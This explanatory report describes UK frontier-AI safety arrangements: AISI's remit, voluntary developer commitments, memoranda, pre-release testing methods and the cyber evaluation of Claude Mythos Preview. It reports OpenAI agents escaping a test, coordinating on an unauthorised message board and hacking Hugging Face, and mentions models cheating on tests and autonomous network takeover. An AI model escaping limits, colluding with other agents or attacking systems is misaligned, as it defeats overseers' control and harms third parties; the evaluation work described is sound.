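# How frontier AI developers and the UK government work together on the safety of large language models

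## Who is involved, and what does UK law require of a frontier developer?

A large language model is an AI system that a company trains on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A model that predicts well enough can hold a conversation, write computer code and, with access to software tools, use a computer by itself to search the web, run programs and send messages. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability yet reached, so which models qualify changes as the technology advances. The companies that train them are called frontier developers. No UK statute deals specifically with frontier models, so none defines which models count.

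Instead, the UK has the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests many of the leading models, often before their public release. The companies give it access voluntarily.

### Why governments want to test models before release

Before releasing a model, a developer can still retrain it, delay it, or strengthen its safeguards, the measures that stop it from helping with harmful requests. After release, the developer has fewer options. It has almost none if the model is open-weight, because anyone can download the model's numerical parameters and run it, and nobody can recall the copies.

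Misuse is the most familiar worry. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) cites a warning from Sir Ken McCallum, head of the domestic security service MI5, about rogue actors' interest in AI for reconnaissance, attack methods and biological weapons. ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs on 30 November 2026 that a cyber attack on the Department for Work and Pensions had been "enabled using AI tools". The authorities had not yet identified the attacker.

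A model can also do damage that nobody asked for. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents, which are models that use software tools to pursue a task with little supervision, escaped the limits of a test. They communicated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, described the incident in a letter to the AI minister, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). AISI believes, but is not certain, that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, as Burnham told MPs. It has also said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace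 human control, calls for global action* (2026).

AI products can also cause ordinary harm to their users or to other people, such as when a chatbot encourages self-harm or an image tool makes a fake nude image of a real person. AISI does little work on these harms. The UK government's *AI Security Institute* (2025), a factsheet on two years of testing, lists the main areas as cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and human influence. The regulators who enforce online safety law deal with most harm to users.

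### The developers

The companies that matter most here are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. All are American except Google DeepMind, which is based in London but owned by Google's American parent company, Alphabet. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind gave evidence to Parliament on 13 October 2026, partly about how they work with AISI. This was the first session of the inquiry that the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee announced in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

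China is the other main source of advanced models, and its developers increasingly release theirs as open weights. The AI Security Institute (AISI) found that two recent Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI doesn't need permission to test a model that anyone can download, but by then the developer can no longer fix problems before release.

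Foreign companies that offer services to people in Britain have duties under British law, including on data protection and online safety. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee (the BIST Committee) therefore overstated the point, at least on a literal reading, when it described the American and Chinese firms behind most of the leading models as beyond the UK's jurisdictional reach. But the Committee is right about model development, because a British official has no straightforward way to compel a company in California to give access to a model it has not yet released.

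### The AI Security Institute

The government set up AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It is part of a government department and no Act of Parliament established it, so ministers can rename it, move it or change its remit, and they have since done all three.

The institute's remit changed when it was renamed in February 2025. As Meyer reported in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (2025), the government said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and it created a team on criminal misuse to work with the Home Office, the interior ministry. Ian Hogarth, then the institute's chair, insisted that it had focused on security from the start, but Meyer pointed out that its earlier work had expressly covered social questions such as bias and the manipulation of public opinion. To him, the institute also no longer appeared to focus on the loss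 of human control over AI. But by December 2025 the government was listing research into loss of control among its responses to AI risk, and a year later AISI was warning the prime minister about it.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which then housed AISI, said in its annual report for the year to March 2026 that the institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, grown to over 100 technical staff and secured access agreements with the major frontier developers (DSIT, 2026). Some of AISI's senior staff came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They know how the companies work, but this also means that AISI and the companies it tests draw their staff from the same small pool.

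AISI's budget is small compared with what the companies spend, but large compared with what other governments spend. DSIT allocated AISI £66 million from its research budget for 2025–26, then £60 million a year until 2029–30, which adds up to £240 million over those four later years. In October 2026 the finance ministry added £120 million, equal to half of that £240 million, for testing new systems and developing technical standards (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). AISI's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which ABC News calls by a newer name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget.

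Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell direct the institute. They wrote the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), which Burnham's office published on the day he gave MPs his warning. Jade Leung, who helped establish AISI, stepped down as its chief technology officer at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons and became vice-chair. At the same time she gave up a second full-time job, as the prime minister's adviser on AI, and the government promised to name a successor in due course, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

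### The ministers, and where AISI now sits

Until July 2026, developers dealt with the UK government mainly through DSIT. Burnham abolished DSIT in his first week as prime minister and divided up its work, with AI policy going to three places. The government argued in the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) that technology is part of every department's work rather than a separate sector of the economy.

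| Department | Main AI responsibilities since July 2026 | Lead ministers |
|---|---|---|
| Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates government | AISI, AI strategy, use of AI in the public sector, a new AI Taskforce | Andy Burnham, Kanishka Narayan |
| Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade | AI adoption in the economy, frontier and emerging technologies | Jonathan Reynolds, Kanishka Narayan |
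| Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport | Online safety and oversight of its regulator, Ofcom; the Government Digital Service | Lisa Nandy |

A Cabinet Office notice of 22 July moved responsibility for AISI to the Cabinet Office. Later events are consistent with this, as the Cabinet Office announced Leung's change of role in September and was one of the two departments that published the AI minister's main speech on the subject in October. AISI's website is out of date. Its pages, including the one that carries the directors' letter of November 2026, still describe the institute as a research organisation within DSIT, a department that no longer exists.

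In September, ministers admitted that parts of the old department had still not been reassigned, as Koopman reported in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (2026). AISI, however, had been assigned to a more powerful part of government than before.

Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, holds a joint post in the Cabinet Office and the business department. He attends Cabinet but is not a full member. Ball, in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (2026), considered AI policy the most fragmented part of the new arrangement and questioned how much of it Narayan would oversee day to day. This view has some basis, since Narayan's two departments cover testing and investment, while the regulator with powers over many chatbots answers to a third department under another minister.

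### A research institute is not a regulator

AISI studies models and gives advice, but it is not a regulator. A regulator is a public body with legal powers to set or enforce rules, for example by demanding information or imposing fines. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can penalise a company that ignores its lawful demands, whereas a company that refuses to work with AISI faces no legal consequences.

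Narayan made the fair point in his October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), that laws need expert institutions behind them. He said early laws to protect children in Britain's mills achieved little because the state could not enforce them, so in 1833 it created a factory inspectorate, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. The Factory Act of 1833 gave those inspectors the right to enter mills, along with powers to make rules and punish breaches. AISI has no right of entry, although it has far more expertise than the inspectors had.

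The BIST Committee pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a new model before release, that a company will disclose an incident, or that anything will happen when AISI and the company disagree about whether a model is safe. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that in 2024 another Commons committee found AISI had been unable to access some developers' models for testing before release, despite what companies had agreed at a summit the previous November. Access was a problem again in September 2026, when the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. Access returned after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026), which concludes that AISI can no longer take it for granted.

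### What the law requires

UK law places no requirements on frontier developers as such. A company may train a frontier model, use it internally and release it to the British public without a licence and without showing its safety tests to any official. It may release the model even if AISI finds a serious weakness. No general rule requires it to report an incident in which a model escapes a test, and Onwurah asked the minister in her letter whether the existing reporting requirements were adequate. The BIST Committee lists each of these points as a gap in the UK's framework, along with the absence of any power to halt a release.

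The same company must also follow the laws that apply to everyone else. Data protection law applies if its chatbot handles personal data about people in Britain, and competition law covers how the company treats its rivals. The Online Safety Act covers some of what chatbots do, and DSIT reported legislative action to ensure that chatbots comply with it. A Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, would strengthen security standards and reporting duties for essential services and their key suppliers, though frontier developers are not its main target.

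This is deliberate. Under what the government calls a "context-based" approach, existing regulators oversee the use of AI in their own fields, and no single rulebook covers the technology. This works best when a harm has a recognisable setting, such as a bank or a social network, and less well for a capability that nobody has used yet. For example, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon belongs to no particular sector, and it harms nobody until someone misuses it. AISI exists to look for this kind of danger.

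Labour promised in 2024 to introduce binding rules for the most powerful models, but Parliament has not yet passed any. Ministers have not ruled them out, and Narayan said in October that the government would legislate "wherever necessary".

### Timeline

- **November 2023:** The UK hosts the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park, and sets up the AI Safety Institute.
- **February 2024:** A House of Lords committee calls government policy on large language models too narrowly focused on safety, as Research Live reported in *UK ‘too focused on safety’ in AI and LLM policy, says Lords* (2024).
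- **May 2024:** A Commons committee finds that some developers have not given the institute access before release.
- **February 2025:** The institute becomes the AI Security Institute.
- **November 2025:** The government introduces the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill.
- **December 2025:** AISI publishes its first Frontier AI Trends Report.
- **July 2026:** OpenAI agents escape a test and hack Hugging Face.
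- **July 2026:** Burnham becomes prime minister, abolishes DSIT and moves AISI to the Cabinet Office.
- **September 2026:** News breaks that the White House has asked developers to withhold new models from AISI.
- **October 2026:** AISI regains access, and the Treasury announces a further £120 million for it.
- **18 November 2026:** The BIST Committee publishes its report on AI safety.
- **30 November 2026:** Burnham tells MPs that AI could outpace human control and makes it the main goal of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

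## What have developers promised the UK government?

Developers first promised the UK government access to their models in June 2023, five months before AISI existed. They made broader promises at two international summits, and since February 2025 several have reached their own agreements with the government. The wording has become more detailed over time, but none of the published texts legally requires a company to hand over a model before release.

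### Early access and the Bletchley summit

Rishi Sunak (2023), then prime minister, announced in his *PM London Tech Week speech* that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the government "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. The access was meant to help the government develop better evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. The Frontier AI Taskforce, AISI's predecessor, was a new team with £100 million to spend on this work.

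Sunak did not specify what the companies would hand over, or when. "Early access" suggests seeing a model before its public release, whereas a company could give "priority access" to a model already on sale, for example by lifting the usual limits on use. *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (The Next Web, 2023) noted that, a week after the speech, it was still unclear what type of data the companies had pledged to share.

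More companies joined in at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where ten governments, the European Union and companies including Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI took part in a session on testing on 2 November 2023. China had signed the summit's general declaration the day before but was not part of this group. The outcome was a chair's summary, the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), in which the participants "recognised the importance" of working together on tests and agreed that models should be tested both before and after deployment. No company promised to provide a particular model, to provide it by a certain date, or to wait for the results.

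The governments accepted a growing role in seeing that outsiders test the models "developed within their countries", which for most frontier models means the United States. The summary preserves the responsibilities of countries where people only use the models, which gives Britain some standing, but it does not give those countries a right of access.

Sunak described a much firmer commitment in the *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), a "landmark agreement" between governments and companies to test new models "before they are released". He also welcomed the companies' willingness to deepen Britain's "privileged access".

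In April 2024 Politico reported that three of the four major developers that had agreed to open their systems to testing before release had not yet done so, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. Those companies had not kept the commitment Sunak described in his speech, but they had not broken any specific promise in the published summary, because it contained none.

### The Seoul commitments

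The companies made their most detailed joint promises on 21 May 2024, the first day of a summit that Britain and South Korea co-hosted. Sixteen companies, including all six of the main developers and China's Zhipu.ai, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The total later reached 20, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text of the commitments. Each company promised to assess the risks of its frontier models, including before deployment. It also promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company could reduce it. A threshold might be a model's ability to guide an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen. If a company could not keep the risk below the threshold, it would not develop or deploy the model. Before the next summit, which France hosted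 in February 2025, each company would publish a safety framework explaining its approach.

The promise to publish a framework is the easiest to check, and the main developers kept it. By March 2025, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from the non-profit evaluator METR, listed frameworks from at least eleven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. These frameworks may come to matter more than their voluntary origin suggests. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored twelve developers on 65 criteria each, noted that legislation now uses the frameworks as a point of reference.

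Almost everything else in the commitments depends on the company's own judgement. The company chooses the threshold, measures its own model against it and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. It considers the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate". It may withhold information from the public if it judges that publishing would reveal sensitive commercial details "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit".

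A company that withholds information from the public should still share it with trusted bodies, including its "home government", which the signatories defined as the government of the country where the company has its headquarters. The British government helped to secure the commitments, but it is the home government of at most one signatory, Google DeepMind, and even that company appears on the government's list of signatories as "Google / Google DeepMind". American companies should share confidential details with the US government first. This distinction became important when the White House intervened in September 2026.

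Several supporters of the commitments saw them as a first step towards law. In the UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, said other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany them. Dan Hendrycks, safety adviser to xAI, said they helped to lay the foundation for domestic regulation. Computer Weekly asked DSIT when it would push for mandatory commitments, and whether voluntary ones were enough given the trouble over access. A spokesperson replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

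### Agreements with individual companies

The Labour government that took office in July 2024 began negotiating with companies one at a time. It mostly used memoranda of understanding, which are signed statements of shared intentions that are not legally binding. The memoranda cover much more than safety.

Anthropic was the first developer to sign a memorandum of understanding with the UK government, on 13 February 2025. Most of the UK Government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) concerns public services, science and economic growth. On safety, the two sides would "continue their research collaboration" through AISI on what AI systems can do and what security risks they pose. The memorandum contains no promise about unreleased models.

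The next two memoranda are more tentative. Cohere, a Canadian developer, signed the UK Government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Cohere on AI opportunities* (2025) in June 2025. Under it, Cohere's work with government on AI security "may include exploring" research with AISI. Cohere's firmest promise was to give its latest models to researchers on two government fellowship programmes. The UK Government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), from July, includes a promise to collaborate on understanding and reducing security risks, then lists what this "may" involve, such as a new programme for sharing technical information with AISI. It ends by stating that it is "voluntary, not legally binding, and without prejudice to any binding agreements". The last phrase allows for ordinary contracts, for example to buy software or protect confidential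 information.

Google DeepMind went further in December 2025. The UK Government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) gives AISI "priority technical access" to the company's frontier models, along with information on signs of accelerating progress, economic effects and new security risks. This is the clearest promise of access in any of the four memoranda but, like the promises of 2023, it leaves unclear whether access comes before release. Priority access could come after release, and the memorandum offers it to support joint research, without mentioning pre-launch testing. The memorandum runs for 36 months, but DSIT, which signed it on behalf of the Crown, ceased to exist after seven.

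Google DeepMind signed a separate research memorandum with AISI on the same day. In *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, Isaac and Larter (2025) wrote for the company that it would share "proprietary models, data and ideas". AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* mentions only data and ideas. Both list research on AI's economic effects and on monitoring a model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes out before answering. The company also listed research on ways a model can harm a user's wellbeing while following instructions correctly.

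Microsoft's partnership with AISI, from May 2026, is narrower and almost entirely about safety. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* announced it alongside a similar agreement with CAISI. Microsoft promised joint work to test its frontier models and assess their safeguards, and research with AISI on how chatbots interact with users in sensitive situations. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* said the testing would happen before deployment, but Microsoft gave no timing.

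| | Anthropic, February 2025 | Cohere, June 2025 | OpenAI, July 2025 | Google DeepMind, December 2025 | Microsoft, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety testing** | No specific promise of access | No specific promise of access | No specific promise; may expand existing partnership with AISI | "Priority technical access" to frontier models for AISI | Joint testing of frontier models and safeguards |
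| **Information sharing** | Data on how people use its models, from its Economic Index | Good practice on AI in defence | Possible new technical programme with AISI | Capabilities, pace of progress, economic effects, security risks | General promise to share lessons |
| **Joint research** | Continues with AISI on capabilities and risks | Possible, on model risks, safeguards and resilience | Possible, on safety and safeguards | Safety, security and resilience, plus a separate research memorandum | Evaluation methods, safeguards, chatbots in sensitive contexts |
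| **Public-service use** | Government information and services online | Tools for civil servants; defence | Across government, possibly including justice, defence and education | "Gemini for Government"; a model grounded in England's curriculum | None announced |
| **Investment** | Explore infrastructure, supply chain and start-up support; no sum | Support for jobs and skills; no sum | Explore infrastructure and AI Growth Zones; no sum | Support for automated laboratories; no financial commitment | None announced |
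| **Legal force** | Voluntary, not binding | Voluntary, not binding | Voluntary, not binding | Voluntary, not binding | Not stated in the announcement |

The government gains information it has no power to demand. For instance, Anthropic's Economic Index uses anonymised conversations with its model Claude to track how AI affects work, which would be hard to capture in official statistics. Ministers also hope for cheaper public services and for new infrastructure in AI Growth Zones, areas the government has set aside for data centres. In July 2025, ITPro's *UK government strikes deal with OpenAI* reported that none of the companies had yet followed through on the infrastructure investment that their agreements made possible.

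The companies gain expert testers. Microsoft explained that tests for national security risks depend on knowledge "uniquely held" by AISI, CAISI and the agencies they work with. A memorandum also brings a company closer to the UK government, a very large customer in a country that already matters to its business. OpenAI (2025) said that the UK was among its top three markets for paid subscribers and that its London office had more than 100 staff. A company that gives AISI access can also tell the public that a government institute has tested its models, which is useful when somebody questions its safety record.

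### One government as tester, customer and host

When DSIT signed the four memoranda, it was responsible for AISI, for bringing AI into public services and for attracting AI companies to Britain. These responsibilities can conflict. A minister who wants a company to build a data centre has a reason to avoid embarrassing it over a poor test result, and so does a department that has just put the company's model into a public service.

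The companies treat these activities as parts of one relationship. DSIT later chose Anthropic to help build an AI assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, and Anthropic said that this work "builds on" the memorandum. In *The next chapter for UK sovereign AI* (2025), OpenAI presented its October 2025 agreement to supply ChatGPT to civil servants at the Ministry of Justice in much the same way. This doesn't prove that either memorandum helped win the business. OpenAI's models, for example, already powered several government tools before it signed its memorandum.

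OpenAI pledged £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, a programme of research grants that AISI leads, according to the UK Government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. That is about a fifth of the roughly £27 million then available, which supports about 60 projects on making AI systems act as people intend. AISI also tests OpenAI's models, and although the grants do not pay for those tests, OpenAI is now a significant funder of a programme that AISI runs.

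Critics of the OpenAI memorandum worried more about data and influence than about testing. According to Computing's *MPs want to see what's behind the curtain in government’s OpenAI deal*, Onwurah called the memorandum "very thin on detail" and asked for guarantees about which public data OpenAI could use for training. Martha Dark of the campaign group Foxglove accused Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, of putting "the big tech fox in charge of the henhouse". DSIT replied that the partnership gave OpenAI no access to government datasets and that any purchase would go through the usual procedures.

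The memoranda contain a similar assurance. Under the Google DeepMind memorandum, which has the longest version, taking part "will neither advantage nor disadvantage" the company in any competition for contracts, and neither side intends to do anything that could create an organisational conflict of interest in future procurement. The other three memoranda each have one sentence on procurement.

This is a reasonable answer to a rival supplier who fears an unfair contest. It is less convincing to someone who doubts AISI's independence, because none of the memoranda includes a barrier between the people who test a company's models and the officials who buy from it or seek its investment. The reorganisation of July 2026 did not create an obvious barrier either, since the Cabinet Office became responsible for both AISI and the use of AI in the public sector.

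The government can argue for keeping these relationships close because its goodwill and its business as a customer are among the few things it can offer developers in return for voluntary access. But this argument holds only if ministers would be willing to put that business at risk over a safety dispute, and none of the memoranda commits them to do so.

### Google and the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro

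Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes how it built and tested a model. Google said the model beat its competitors by "meaningful margins", and within days made it available to all free users. On 3 April, Google's head of product for Gemini said the company had not published a card because the release was "experimental", and that it had already run safety tests.

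Journalists then asked whether AISI had tested the model. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that Google did not answer the question in its statement, although the company had given AISI earlier Gemini models. On 16 April, 22 days after the release, Google published a short model card that did not mention outside testing. On 28 April it added a 17-page document with details of its evaluations. Google had found "significant" though not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking, and it referred to "third-party external testers" without naming them.

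In August, some 60 parliamentarians from Westminster and the devolved legislatures signed the *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), which the campaign group PauseAI UK organised and addressed to Google DeepMind's chief executive. They accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments and called the release "a troubling breach of trust". They asked the company to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish a timetable for future safety reports, and to state for each release who had tested the model and when.

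Google said that it was fulfilling its public commitments. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) quotes a spokesperson as saying that Google's models "undergo rigorous safety checks, including by U.K. AISI", and that "Gemini 2.5 is no exception". But the company told TIME that it had shared the model with AISI only after its release on 25 March, so AISI's findings could not have influenced the decision to release it.

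How far Google broke its word depends on which promise is considered. In the first paragraph of the Seoul commitments, companies promised to assess risks before deployment and to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". Google said it had run its own tests before deployment, and the wording did not strictly require it to consider outside ones. Even *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, by the campaign group PauseAI, claims only that Google violated the "spirit" of this promise.

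The complaint is much stronger on the eighth paragraph, in which companies promised to explain "how, if at all" governments and other outsiders take part in assessing their models. Google did not publicly say for five months whether AISI had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, even when reporters asked. Explaining this only after dozens of parliamentarians had complained is a poor way to keep a promise of transparency, although Google could argue that the paragraph has no deadline.

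Nobody was responsible for deciding whether Google had kept its commitments. In July an MP or peer had asked the government to assess this, and Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025) records the reply from the minister Feryal Clark. She said the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements" and that AISI was in discussion with all the major developers. She welcomed Google's latest safety framework but did not say whether the company had complied.

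Other companies had worse records than Google. xAI released Grok 4 in July and had published no safety report for it by late August. OpenAI took 22 days to publish a report for its Deep Research tool and published none for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was "not a frontier model". The Seoul text gives this argument some support, since it covers only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, but it also lets a company exempt a model by describing it as less advanced. Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director, told TIME that the campaign had concentrated on Google because of its proximity.

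Google DeepMind signed its memorandum with the government less than four months after the letter. The memorandum gives AISI priority access, but it does not define deployment or set a timetable for safety reports. The company has become more open about who tests its models. Isaac and Larter named AISI and three outside firms (Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode), but gave no dates for any of the tests.

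## What happens when AISI tests a model before release?

AISI has been testing models before release since early 2024. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which AISI published in October 2024, is the fullest public account of how it does this and describes parts of the procedure as a pilot. Reports on later tests show some of the changes since then.

### Choosing a model and preparing the test

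AISI concentrates on models that are likely to match or beat the best existing ones. It can't measure a model's abilities before it has the model, so it uses the computing power used in training as a rough guide, since more computing power usually produces a more capable model. AISI accepts that this method could miss a dangerous model. It also considers how accessible a system will be, according to a summary of AISI's criteria by the trade association techUK (2024).

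The developer then has to agree. The memoranda leave the details open, so AISI and the company must decide for each model which version the testers will receive, when, and with what information.

AISI keeps the work secret from the start. It gives each main company and each pre-release test its own code name, and restricts the material to staff on a named list. An unreleased model is a valuable commercial secret, and the tests can reveal how to misuse it.

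AISI designs and reviews the tests and drafts the report before the model arrives. This saves time when a release is close and makes it harder for the testers to decide afterwards that the most striking result was the one they had been looking for.

### What the testers can use and see

The simplest form of access is the interface that customers will use. It shows how the finished product behaves, but it can hide what the model can do. If a tester asks for help making a toxin and the model refuses, the tester learns that the safeguards worked once, but not whether the model could have helped.

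AISI also asks for a "helpful-only" version of the model, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests, and wants to be able to switch the other safeguards on and off. By comparing the versions, testers can measure separately what the model can do and how well the safeguards prevent it. Measuring what the model can do matters even if the safeguards are good, because somebody may later find a way around them.

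AISI also wants to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small set of examples, because this can bring out abilities that ordinary questions don't. And it wants to talk regularly with the company's own testers about the safeguards and the results they already have.

Access to a model's chain of thought varies between companies. When Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four models for AISI, they could read the full chain of thought of Anthropic's three models but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5. Without the chain of thought, a tester can see what a model did but has less evidence of why, or of whether it treated the task as a possible test.

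AISI wants companies to promise not to record its queries, because a developer that kept them could train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident. It also avoids revealing its full methods to the companies. This protects the tests, but it leaves a developer with less information to check a result it disputes.

The time available determines how thorough a test can be. In 2024 AISI was trying out three levels:

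- **Light:** automated tests across many subjects. These take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting.
- **Standard:** one to two weeks of testing, with some work by hand, if the light tests suggest a worrying increase in ability.
- **Elevated:** several weeks of testing by experts, sometimes including studies with human volunteers, after a large jump in ability or a concerning result.

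AISI called this its "ideal end state". If a developer provides a model only a week before launch, there is no time for the third level, even if the early results are worrying. AISI considered doing most of the work on an earlier, similar model, but had not decided how similar the two would need to be.

### The main kinds of test

Sets of questions are the quickest tests to run. For example, AISI might describe a failed laboratory experiment and ask the model what went wrong. Experts write a marking guide, a second language model marks the answers, and AISI checks its marks against those of human experts. AISI can cover many subjects this way in a few days. But these tests differ from how most people would misuse a model, and AISI warns against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone.

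A score is also hard to interpret without a comparison. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's public report on that model's safety, includes a test of 322 questions on virology experiments, supplied by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. GPT-6 Astra answered about 56% correctly, which would be a poor mark in most exams but is well above the 22% that 36 virologists averaged. AISI makes similar comparisons, such as between models and PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols.

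AISI's most direct test with people is an "uplift" study, which compares volunteers who attempt a task with the model's help to people who use existing tools such as internet search. AISI has to choose a harmless task that resembles a dangerous one. These studies are slow, so AISI uses them mainly to work out which scores on its quicker tests should cause concern.

Agent tasks test what a model can do over many steps. AISI connects the model to software, known as scaffolding, that lets it run commands, see the results and try again. Many of these tasks are "capture the flag" challenges, a format borrowed from hacking competitions. The testers hide a "flag" in a computer system, and the model has to find and exploit a weakness to reach it. Marking is easy because the testers only have to check whether the model produced the flag.

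Each capture-the-flag challenge tests a single skill, but a real attacker has to combine many. AISI builds simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, to test whether a model can do the same. The model must move from one machine to the next, collecting passwords and privileges as it goes.

AISI also employs experts to probe models in a more open-ended way. The experts might ask a model for help with each step of a particular crime, or give it a broad goal such as "make a lot of money" and see how far it gets. Other teams study models' autonomy and influence on people. AISI has published a test of whether a model could copy itself to other computers, and another of whether it identifies itself as an AI when a user asks.

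### Inspect

AISI writes its tests in Inspect, software that it released as open source in April 2024. Each test has a set of tasks, a procedure for giving them to a model, and a method of scoring the results. Testers can change one part and keep the others, for instance by running the same tasks on a new model or giving the model better tools. This is useful when a model arrives with little notice, and it makes results easier to compare.

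Anyone can use Inspect, including the developers whose models AISI tests. AISI has since added a collection of ready-made evaluations, a toolkit for running agents in isolation, and Inspect Scout, which helps testers analyse transcripts of what a model did. Testers need the transcripts because they cannot tell from a score alone whether a model lacked the skill, refused, or cheated.

AISI can publish the software while keeping its most sensitive questions private. If those questions became public, they could help someone misuse a model. They could also end up in training data, so a model might score well by remembering the answers.

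### From the results to the release

AISI aims to report to the developer before launch, while the company can still act on the findings. A description of an attack that got past the safeguards is especially useful, because the company can try to block that attack and AISI can then try again. In 2024, AISI was still working out how to tell companies about findings that involve national security.

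The company still decides whether to release the model. AISI described itself as a "supplementary layer of oversight" when it set out its approach in February 2024, and it does not certify models as safe. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group advises on the safeguards, and leadership decides whether they are good enough.

The public may learn about a test from AISI or from the developer's system card, but some tests are not made public. AISI has said that it cannot publish all its results because they often contain sensitive material. In late 2024 it published the results of pre-release tests that it ran jointly with its American counterpart on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. More recent publications tend to cover one type of risk at a time.

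### A worked case: Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public, mainly because of its skill at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It gave access to organisations that maintain important software, for defensive work only. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing, and its findings came out six days after the announcement.

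The first part of AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* used capture-the-flag challenges at several levels of difficulty. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-level challenges, which no model had been able to complete before April 2025. AISI ran each of the harder challenges five times and let the model read and write up to 50 million tokens (words or parts of words) per attempt.

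The second part used a cyber range called The Last Ones, which simulates an attack on a company's network. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them. Mythos Preview had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. It was the first model to take over the whole network, which it did in three attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

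Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. Three successes would be unsurprising if the true rate were anywhere between about 11% and 60%. They do show that the model can complete the attack, and an attacker who can keep trying may need only one success.

Mythos Preview failed to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which imitates the systems that control industrial equipment. AISI warned that this failure should not be very reassuring, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office network and the test therefore showed little about its skill with industrial controls.

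AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business systems by itself once it had access to the network, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. AISI's ranges had no defenders watching the network and none of the security tools that many companies use, and the model faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI had also given the model network access and told it to attack. It expected the model to do better with more than 100 million tokens.

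Later tests on the same ranges produced these results:

| Model | The Last Ones: complete takeovers | Cooling Tower: completed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | None |
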